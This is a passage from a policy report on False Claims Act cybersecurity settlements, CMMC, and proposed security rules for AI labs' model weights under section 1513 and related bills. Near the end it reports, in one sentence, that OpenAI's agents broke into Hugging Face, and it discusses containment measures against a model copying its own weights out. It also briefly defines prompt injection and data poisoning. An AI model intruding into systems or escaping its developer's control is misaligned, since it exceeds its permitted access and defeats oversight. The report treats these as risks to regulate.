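The company admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements until February 2023. If they were fully in place by then, it fixed its security before the subpoena arrived but corrected its score only afterwards. It later told SecurityWeek that a third party had validated its score of 110. If contractors had to report what their consultants found, the Pentagon could have learned of the gap in 2022. Instead, it learned through a lawsuit by a whistleblower, who received $851,000.

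### ILC Dover and liability without a breach

ILC Dover and its affiliate ILC Astrospace worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. In November 2018 and again in September 2024, outside consultants allegedly told them that their systems failed to meet dozens of the requirements in SP 800-171. The Legal 500 reports that the companies would have scored -59 the first time and 21 the second. They allegedly had no adequate security plan from which to calculate a score. ILC Astrospace had posted no score for almost four years, and the government considered ILC Dover's score invalid.

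The government also alleged that the companies stored protected engineering documents with a cloud provider without checking its security. According to Arnold & Porter, the whistleblower's example was the use of standard Office 365 for email instead of the version for government contractors. Crowell & Moring reports that he also alleged ILC Dover had "no organizational system" for identifying which contracts involved CUI. If he was right, the company couldn't have scored itself accurately even with a good plan, because it didn't know which computers to assess.

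Artiga-Purcell (2026) points out in *Defense Contractor Deal Shows Cyber Attestations' FCA Risk* that the government's announcement described no breach. The Act doesn't require one, because the alleged harm is that the government paid for security it didn't get. Without valid scores, the companies were also allegedly ineligible for some of the contracts they won, which is a more direct link to payment. Enforcement can therefore begin before anyone steals anything, and unlike the 72-hour reporting rule, it doesn't depend on the company noticing an intruder.

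Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) notes that half of the $13 million, or $6.5 million, was restitution, which suggests that the government settled for double its losses. Triple damages would have been $19.5 million, before penalties. The whistleblower received $2.35 million, and the companies paid another $180,000 to settle separate claims, apparently over his allegation that they had fired him for raising concerns.

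ILC did not admit liability, and the settlement doesn't require it to repair its systems or accept a monitor. The government recovered money but gained no new way to check whether the data is now safe. The ordinary contract clauses still apply, but they were in place throughout the alleged failures.

The whistleblower also sued Gray Analytics, an accredited CMMC assessment firm that had worked for ILC. He dropped that claim, along with claims against ILC's former and current owners. Courts therefore still haven't decided whether an assessor can be liable for a client's false claims, which would become important if the Pentagon restored third-party certification.

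### Does the threat deter contractors?

Few contractors face a case. Of the roughly 80,000 companies thought to hold CUI, about 11 have settled over clause 7012 since 2021. Cybersecurity cases accounted for less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion the government recovered under the Act in fiscal year 2025.

For a small company, the settlements are also not much larger than the cost of complying. The SBA estimated the cost of Level 2 with a self-assessment at $388,600, while Swiss Automation paid $421,234 and LOGZONE paid $507,144. On those figures, a company that cared only about money would need to expect a more than three-in-four chance of a settlement before compliance looked cheaper. Legal fees, lost contracts and the possibility of a much larger judgment strengthen the deterrent, but the chance of a settlement is so low that they would have to be enormous to make compliance the cheaper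 choice.

Enforcement is also slow. The 2022 suit against Swiss Automation settled in December 2025, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCA Settlement Signals Increased Cybersecurity Focus* (2025). The whistleblower at Honeywell also sued in 2022, and the company settled in September 2026. A suit can stay sealed for much of that time, so other contractors can't learn from it. But nobody outside the government knows how many sealed suits are pending, and that uncertainty may worry contractors more than the short list of settlements does.

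LOGZONE reported a perfect score in October 2021, and DIBCAC gave it -170 in February 2024, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*, so the government's case didn't need an insider. The case still took more than two years to settle. The government alleged that the failures continued until March 2025, 13 months after its own assessors found them. If the Navy kept paying during those months, LOGZONE would have had a good materiality argument under Escobar for that period. An agency that discovers poor security and does nothing may weaken the government's later case.

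Whistleblowers started the cases behind 11 of the 17 settlements that Arnold & Porter counts, and they typically had some responsibility for the company's IT or security. But a ten-person machine shop has no director of cybersecurity, and its employees may not know what score the owner posted. The Act therefore probably works best against companies large enough to employ someone who understands the requirements and disagrees with management.

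Whistleblowers also risk their jobs. The National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities* reports that the Honeywell whistleblower said the company had effectively forced her out for raising concerns. She received $375,823, more than four years after filing her suit. An employee who expects the same might reasonably keep quiet.

The settlements also leave the law unclear. Arnold & Porter notes that very few companies have fought these cases in court, so judges have had little chance to decide how Escobar's materiality test applies to a security score, or how much a missing safeguard costs the government. Most defendants deny liability, and settling may be cheaper than winning. The number of settlements is therefore a poor measure of how many contractors committed fraud. It probably understates the total, since so few companies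 are investigated, but some that settled may have had a good defense.

### The constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits

Some judges doubt that Congress can let private people sue on the government's behalf. The Constitution gives executive power to the President, and critics say that power includes choosing whom to sue for defrauding the United States. Justice Clarence Thomas raised the issue in a 2023 dissent. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first to hold the whistleblower provisions unconstitutional. She reasoned that a whistleblower acts as an officer of the United States without having been appointed.

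The Eleventh Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reversed her decision on 1 September. An officer must hold a continuing position, and the court found that a whistleblower doesn't. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court reached this finding because the role ends with the case, pays at most once and can't pass to anyone else. The court left open whether whistleblowers exercise significant government authority. It also sent back to the district court the arguments that the provisions take executive power from the President and interfere with his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

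Every appeals court that has ruled on such challenges has rejected them, but Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have said that the Supreme Court should consider the question in a suitable case. Two judges on the Fifth Circuit have also expressed doubts. Another challenge reached the Third Circuit in an appeal against a $1.64 billion award, but that case has gone to mediation and may end without a ruling.

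The best defense of the provisions is that the government keeps control of whistleblowers' suits. In the Ventavia case, a whistleblower challenged the integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government first declined to take over her suit, then later had it dismissed against her wishes. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026.

If the Supreme Court struck down the provisions, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases, as it did against LOGZONE and the military health contractor. But it would lose the source of most of its cybersecurity cases and need referrals from government assessors, who reach few companies.

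### What would carry over to an AI lab

The Act covers a lab only when someone asks for federal money. If a lab publishes a policy promising to protect its weights from criminal groups and then leaves them on researchers' laptops, it hasn't made a false claim to the government. Customers or investors might have other legal remedies, but a whistleblower couldn't sue under the Act.

A lab's promise can become relevant to the Act if the lab repeats it to win federal work. Suppose a lab's bid says that only 50 people can copy its weights, and the agency chooses the lab partly for that reason. If the real number is 500 and the lab knows it, the false statement helped win the contract, and the lab's later invoices could be false claims. The same would be true under an other transaction agreement, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, because the Act doesn't require an ordinary contract.

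Two companies that sold commercial technology to agencies have already settled such cases. Verizon agreed to pay $4.1 million in 2023 over an IT service that allegedly didn't fully meet certain security requirements, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million in 2025 over its genetic sequencing machines. The government alleged that Illumina had falsely claimed to follow recognized security standards when designing the machines' software, and it didn't need to show that anyone had broken into a machine. The Illumina case is the closest parallel to a lab selling a model, because the alleged falsehood concerned the product's security rather than the protection of government documents.

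The Honeywell case comes closer to the situation of a lab that develops advanced technology and does some defense work. It concerned quantum computing services for the Pentagon, and the alleged failures were on the separate "Gray Network" that the company used for those contracts. But as with clause 7012, a lab could keep its Pentagon work in an enclave, describe the enclave truthfully, and neglect the security of the cluster holding its main models without making a false claim.

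Even if an agreement covered those models, damages would reflect what the government lost on the agreement, not the harm a stolen model could do. For an award with a $200 million ceiling, triple damages could not exceed $600 million before penalties, and settlements so far suggest the sum would be far smaller. The ILC Dover settlement, the largest for failing to protect data, equals 6.5 percent of the $200 million ceiling.

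Labs have many technically skilled employees who would notice a false statement about security. The reward might attract them less than staff at a defense supplier, because an engineer at a frontier lab may hold company shares worth more than the $2.35 million that ILC's whistleblower received. The government could also ask a court to dismiss a suit against a lab, as it did in the vaccine case, if it decided that the suit conflicted with its plans for AI.

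Congress could let insiders sue labs that take no federal money by including rewards and protections for whistleblowers in any law on the security of model weights. Such a law would need its own penalties, since a court can't triple the government's losses if the government has paid nothing.

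## What security rules are governments writing for AI models?

The closest thing to a CMMC for AI labs is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements for the companies that supply its AI systems, and to base them on CMMC as far as feasible. Almost a year after the law took effect, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any requirements. The European Union and California have rules that also cover labs with no defense work, but they let labs choose most of their own security measures.

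### What section 1513 protects

The U.S. Congress defined the protected technology as any AI system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. The definition lists source code, model weights, details of methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy.

This definition could cover weights that clause 7012 misses, because it is based on the model rather than on the systems that hold government information. If the Pentagon licenses a lab's commercial model and runs a copy on its own network, the lab's original weights aren't CUI, but they are arguably a component of a system the Pentagon has acquired, wherever the lab keeps them.

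A lab could argue that the Pentagon acquired only its own copy of the model, or only access if it subscribes to a chatbot. Congress gave this argument some support by telling the Pentagon to tailor the requirements narrowly, where practicable, to the technology that each company develops, deploys, stores or hosts. The Pentagon will have to decide what the requirements cover when it writes the contract clause. If it accepts the lab's argument, the lab's other copies would remain as exposed as they are under clause 7012.

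The framework must address theft and accidental exposure of AI systems and data, tampering, and supply chain risks. Supply chain risks include counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which an attacker adds corrupted examples to the training data so that the model learns something its developer didn't intend. The framework must also cover incident reporting and continuous monitoring, which would partly answer Davies's objection that an assessment shows security at only one moment.

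The list also includes insider threats, but only in connection with the Pentagon's own workforce. Congress wrote the list as a minimum, so the Pentagon can add the labs' employees. It would need to, because CMMC doesn't stop authorized staff from copying weights.

### How the requirements scale with risk

The Pentagon must make its requirements proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of someone stealing or tampering with a system. It must prioritize the most capable systems, which attackers are likely to want most. The strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the federal computer systems used for work such as intelligence, military command and handling classified information.

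Although Congress started from the middle tier, it set its strictest requirements close to those of the classified tier, so CMMC Level 3 would not be enough for the most capable models. But Congress didn't specify which features of national security systems the labs must copy. If "similar" protection meant a security clearance for everyone who handles the weights, labs would have the same staffing problem that makes classification a poor fit for them.

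Other instructions to the Pentagon could weaken the requirements. It must weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the harm of slowing AI development. A lab could cite this to oppose a rule that stopped researchers from using their usual debugging tools on the weights. Where feasible, the Pentagon must also design its strictest requirements for all its software, though it may add parts specific to highly capable AI. A cap on outgoing data would need that exception, because it does little to protect a small program.

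### Whom it binds and whom it misses

Section 1513 binds any company that has "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. The words "other agreement" should cover other transaction agreements, such as the one Anthropic signed in 2025, which the ordinary DFARS clauses don't automatically cover. The section also applies to cloud companies that host a model for the Pentagon. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

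A lab that has no agreement with the Pentagon has no duties under section 1513, however capable its models are. Anthropic may soon be in that position, if it isn't already. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon left the company out of its deals after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, named Anthropic's Mythos as an example of the "cyber weapons" that concerned him. Section 1513 would not cover Mythos once the 2025 agreement ends.

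The administration has made it easier for this to happen to other labs. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026), he told national security agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, which could include limiting how the government uses their products. A lab that lost its agreement this way would probably lose its security duties too, even though its weights would be just as attractive to thieves.

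Labs can also supply the Pentagon indirectly. If a software company builds a planning tool on a lab's model and sells it to the Army, the software company has the agreement and the lab may have none. The Pentagon could require contractors to pass the security terms on, as it does with clause 7012. The General Services Administration has had a similar clause for civilian purchases of language models since 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors must pass certain duties to subcontractors that handle government data, and may be responsible for models they don't control. But that clause protects the government's data, so the theft of a lab's weights would not necessarily breach it.

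### What the Pentagon has done so far

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The Pentagon had to draw up a plan with timelines and update Congress by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*. That date has passed, as the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* notes, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the update, the framework or a DFARS rule. Congress didn't require it to publish the update, so it may have sent one privately to the congressional defense committees.

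Crowell & Moring points out that CMMC also began with a provision in a defense act. Its first phase started almost six years after that provision. At the same pace, the AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031, and the models they were written for would be long out of date by then.

The Pentagon can write contract terms for AI faster than that. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into their purchases of language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes the standard contract language that the Pentagon had issued by October 2026. Contractors get 15 business days to respond to a notice that a model's output may break the rules, and the Pentagon intends to treat compliance as a material contract requirement. A security clause with the same wording would make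 a False Claims Act case somewhat easier, though under the Escobar decision a label alone doesn't make a requirement material. Security rules are harder to write than rules about outputs, so the comparison shows only that the ordinary contracting process isn't the main obstacle to them.

A companion provision, section 1512, concerns how the Pentagon secures its own AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), from a database of AI laws, gives its text. Congress required a department-wide policy within 180 days, which also meant 16 June. The policy must address attacks specific to AI, including these:

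- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when someone loads the file
- prompt injection, which plants instructions in text that the model will read
- model extraction, which includes distillation

The Pentagon also had to review its AI security and report to the Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026, listing the gaps it found and any new legal powers it needed. Three weeks before the deadline, another opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, argued that the report could matter far beyond the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the report.

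Section 1533 of the same act requires a Pentagon team to write a separate framework by June 2027 for assessing AI models themselves, and that framework must include security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). If the Pentagon doesn't coordinate the two frameworks, a lab could have to meet one set of security requirements as a supplier and another for its model.

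### What extending CMMC means now

Congress told the Pentagon to extend CMMC to AI, and seven months later the Pentagon suspended third-party certification. The Pentagon can still follow the instruction, but if it only added AI requirements to the current program, the labs would check their own compliance. Defense contractors' record of doing so gives little reason to rely on that, and the labs would be assessing themselves against requirements that nobody has applied before.

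To cover a lab's own weights, the Pentagon would have to change what triggers CMMC as well as adding requirements. Amending the regulation would normally involve public comment, and the reform task force's proposals may change the program at the same time.

Congress left the Pentagon some ways around this. The requirement to build on CMMC applies only "to the maximum extent feasible", and the Pentagon may also draw on its other cybersecurity frameworks. It can amend the DFARS "or take other similar action", which would probably allow a class deviation or terms negotiated into each lab's agreement. Either would be much faster than a new regulation, but a later official could withdraw it just as quickly.

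Government assessors are the most practical substitute for private ones, though the Pentagon would need to extend the DFARS assessment clause beyond SP 800-171. Inspecting a dozen labs would add little bureaucracy for most suppliers, so using government assessors would fit the administration's direction, which the Washington Examiner article summarizes as "move faster, cut bureaucracy, and keep the security requirement real".

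### The next defense act

The defense act for fiscal year 2027 was almost finished in early December 2026. The House had passed its version on 22 July, but the Senate hadn't voted on its version, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December that lawmakers expected to release the final text within days, with three bills attached that would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those bills don't protect model weights directly, but they could make a stolen model harder to run in China.

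Most of the changes proposed for AI security concern subjects other than protecting model weights. A summary of a May 2026 subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, lists no change to section 1513 of the 2026 act. (The draft reuses the numbers 1512 and 1513 for provisions on deploying AI models quickly and on autonomous weapons.) The draft would create a program to report, track and fix incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems within the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a proposed DFARS change that would stop companies from training commercial models on government data. Like the civilian clause, this change would protect the government from its suppliers but would not protect the suppliers' weights from theft.

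In early June a member of the House Armed Services Committee proposed that the Pentagon's chief information officer brief Congress on the "ongoing CMMC program review" (House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026)). The Pentagon suspended certification about six weeks later, so its doubts about the program began before the suspension.

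Democrats won both chambers in November, so if Congress doesn't pass the act before 3 January 2027, the bills expire and work starts again under Democratic committee leaders. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, wants more public testimony from Pentagon officials and more scrutiny of contracts with private companies. He could use those hearings to ask what has happened to section 1513.

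### A bill that would make labs report their security

A separate Senate bill, S. 5601, would ask for information before setting any standard. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA, it would cover companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years or use a model from a company that did. A small software firm that used a lab's model would therefore be exempt unless it had or sought at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts.

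These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access, manage suppliers, reduce insider threats and prevent theft of model weights. They would also report known or suspected thefts, espionage and sabotage that affected the security of their models. They would submit the information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. If they learned of an acute national security risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon, which would have seven days to inform the Armed Services Committees.

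Unlike clause 7012, S. 5601 would require a lab with large enough Pentagon contracts to report the theft of its main model from its research cluster. The bill's certifications would also give the Justice Department a specific statement to test every three months, instead of CMMC's yearly affirmation. But a lab could comply by truthfully reporting poor security, so the bill would work only if Pentagon officials read the reports and were willing to turn down a lab whose models they wanted.

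Banks told DefenseScoop that the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Its notification system came from an earlier bill, S. 4656, which Gillibrand introduced in June. S. 4656 counts the theft or unauthorized acquisition of model weights as a reportable incident, and covers some cases in which a model acts autonomously. To become law, each bill would need to pass the House and Senate and get the President's signature, or become part of a later defense act.

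### Rules that don't depend on a defense contract

The table compares five rules, which differ in what triggers them, what standard they set, who checks that companies follow them and what happens to those that don't.

| Rule | Trigger | Security standard | Checker | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1513 | An agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon | A framework not yet published | Undecided | Probably contract remedies and the False Claims Act |
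| S. 5601 (a bill) | Large Pentagon AI contracts and heavy research spending | None, only reports | The Pentagon reviews the reports | Probably the same |
| Executive Order 14409 | The lab volunteers | None for weights | Federal agencies test the model | None |
| EU AI Act | Offering one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | "Adequate" cybersecurity | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
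| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The company's own published framework | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

The federal model reviews whose terms were still unpublished in October come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Developers may give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before release if the model meets classified thresholds for cyber ability (Mondaq, *AI*, 2026). An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days, and the final order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The review could show the government that a model is worth stealing, but it doesn't examine how well the lab guards the weights.

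The White House accord of September 2026 goes further by providing for outside auditors. But it is voluntary, so a company that broke its promises would probably face no penalty unless it had repeated them in a bid for federal work.

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose this risk. The requirement covers weights a company makes for itself, even if it has no government customers. Unlike clause 7012, the Act does not list minimum requirements. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, which gives them flexibility but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a lab is falling short.

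California's law penalizes a lab for breaking its published promises, which the False Claims Act doesn't cover. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer, and the attorney general can sue if the developer doesn't follow it. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a lab might reduce its legal risk by promising less. The law's reporting duty is also narrow. Under the 2025 text, a theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a lab's best model without triggering that duty.

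Illinois's S.B. 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent third-party audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq. These audits would be more frequent than CMMC's, but if labs choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will have the same conflict of interest as CMMC. It will also face the same shortage of people who know large AI clusters.

Congress could override some of these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined third-party audits with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. They have also introduced the FRONTIER Act. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that, under an outline Trahan published on 19 November, states could generally still enforce laws at least as protective as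 the federal minimum. RAND's measures and the NIST requirements would also work best as minimum standards.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by pushing for the bill to cover containment as well, meaning measures that keep a model from escaping the systems where its developer runs it. Some of these measures would also stop thieves. For instance, a cap on outgoing data limits copying of the weights by a spy as well as by the model itself.

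### The argument over a defense-style tier

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, lobbied for the provision that became section 1513. ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that people often overlook security risks that could let adversaries manipulate military AI, and that purchasing rules give suppliers a market incentive to design for security from the start. The requirements would also set a minimum defense against model theft and poisoned training data. This argument is strong for a company that mainly serves the Pentagon but weaker for a frontier lab, which could decide that the Pentagon's money isn't worth the restrictions.

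Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, puts the responsibility on the companies. He said in June that they had to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that could serve as weapons, and he praised OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for agreeing that government review before release was a good idea. Voluntary cooperation can start in weeks, without the Pentagon having to agree on a standard, and it avoids the legal disputes that followed the June export-control letter to Anthropic. But it relies on labs staying willing when security becomes expensive, and it can quickly break down over an unrelated dispute, as the government's relations with Anthropic show.

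The administration's objection to licensing doesn't apply directly to section 1513, because a lab can refuse the Pentagon's terms and still develop and sell its models. It would apply if Congress imposed the same security duties on every frontier lab and also required government approval before training or release. Congress could avoid the objection by requiring protection and inspections without making them a condition of doing business, as the EU did with its cybersecurity duty.

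Rules of this kind may also be too vague to change anything. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) welcomed sections of the same act on how intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but warned that they could become a "box-checking exercise" unless agencies turned general criteria into concrete specifications. Section 1513 has the same weakness, since words like "proportional" and "similar" leave almost everything to the Pentagon. The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 are at least specific enough for an assessor to mark a company down for missing one. A lab can't fail section 1513 until the Pentagon writes similarly specific requirements, such as a limit on how many people may copy the weights.
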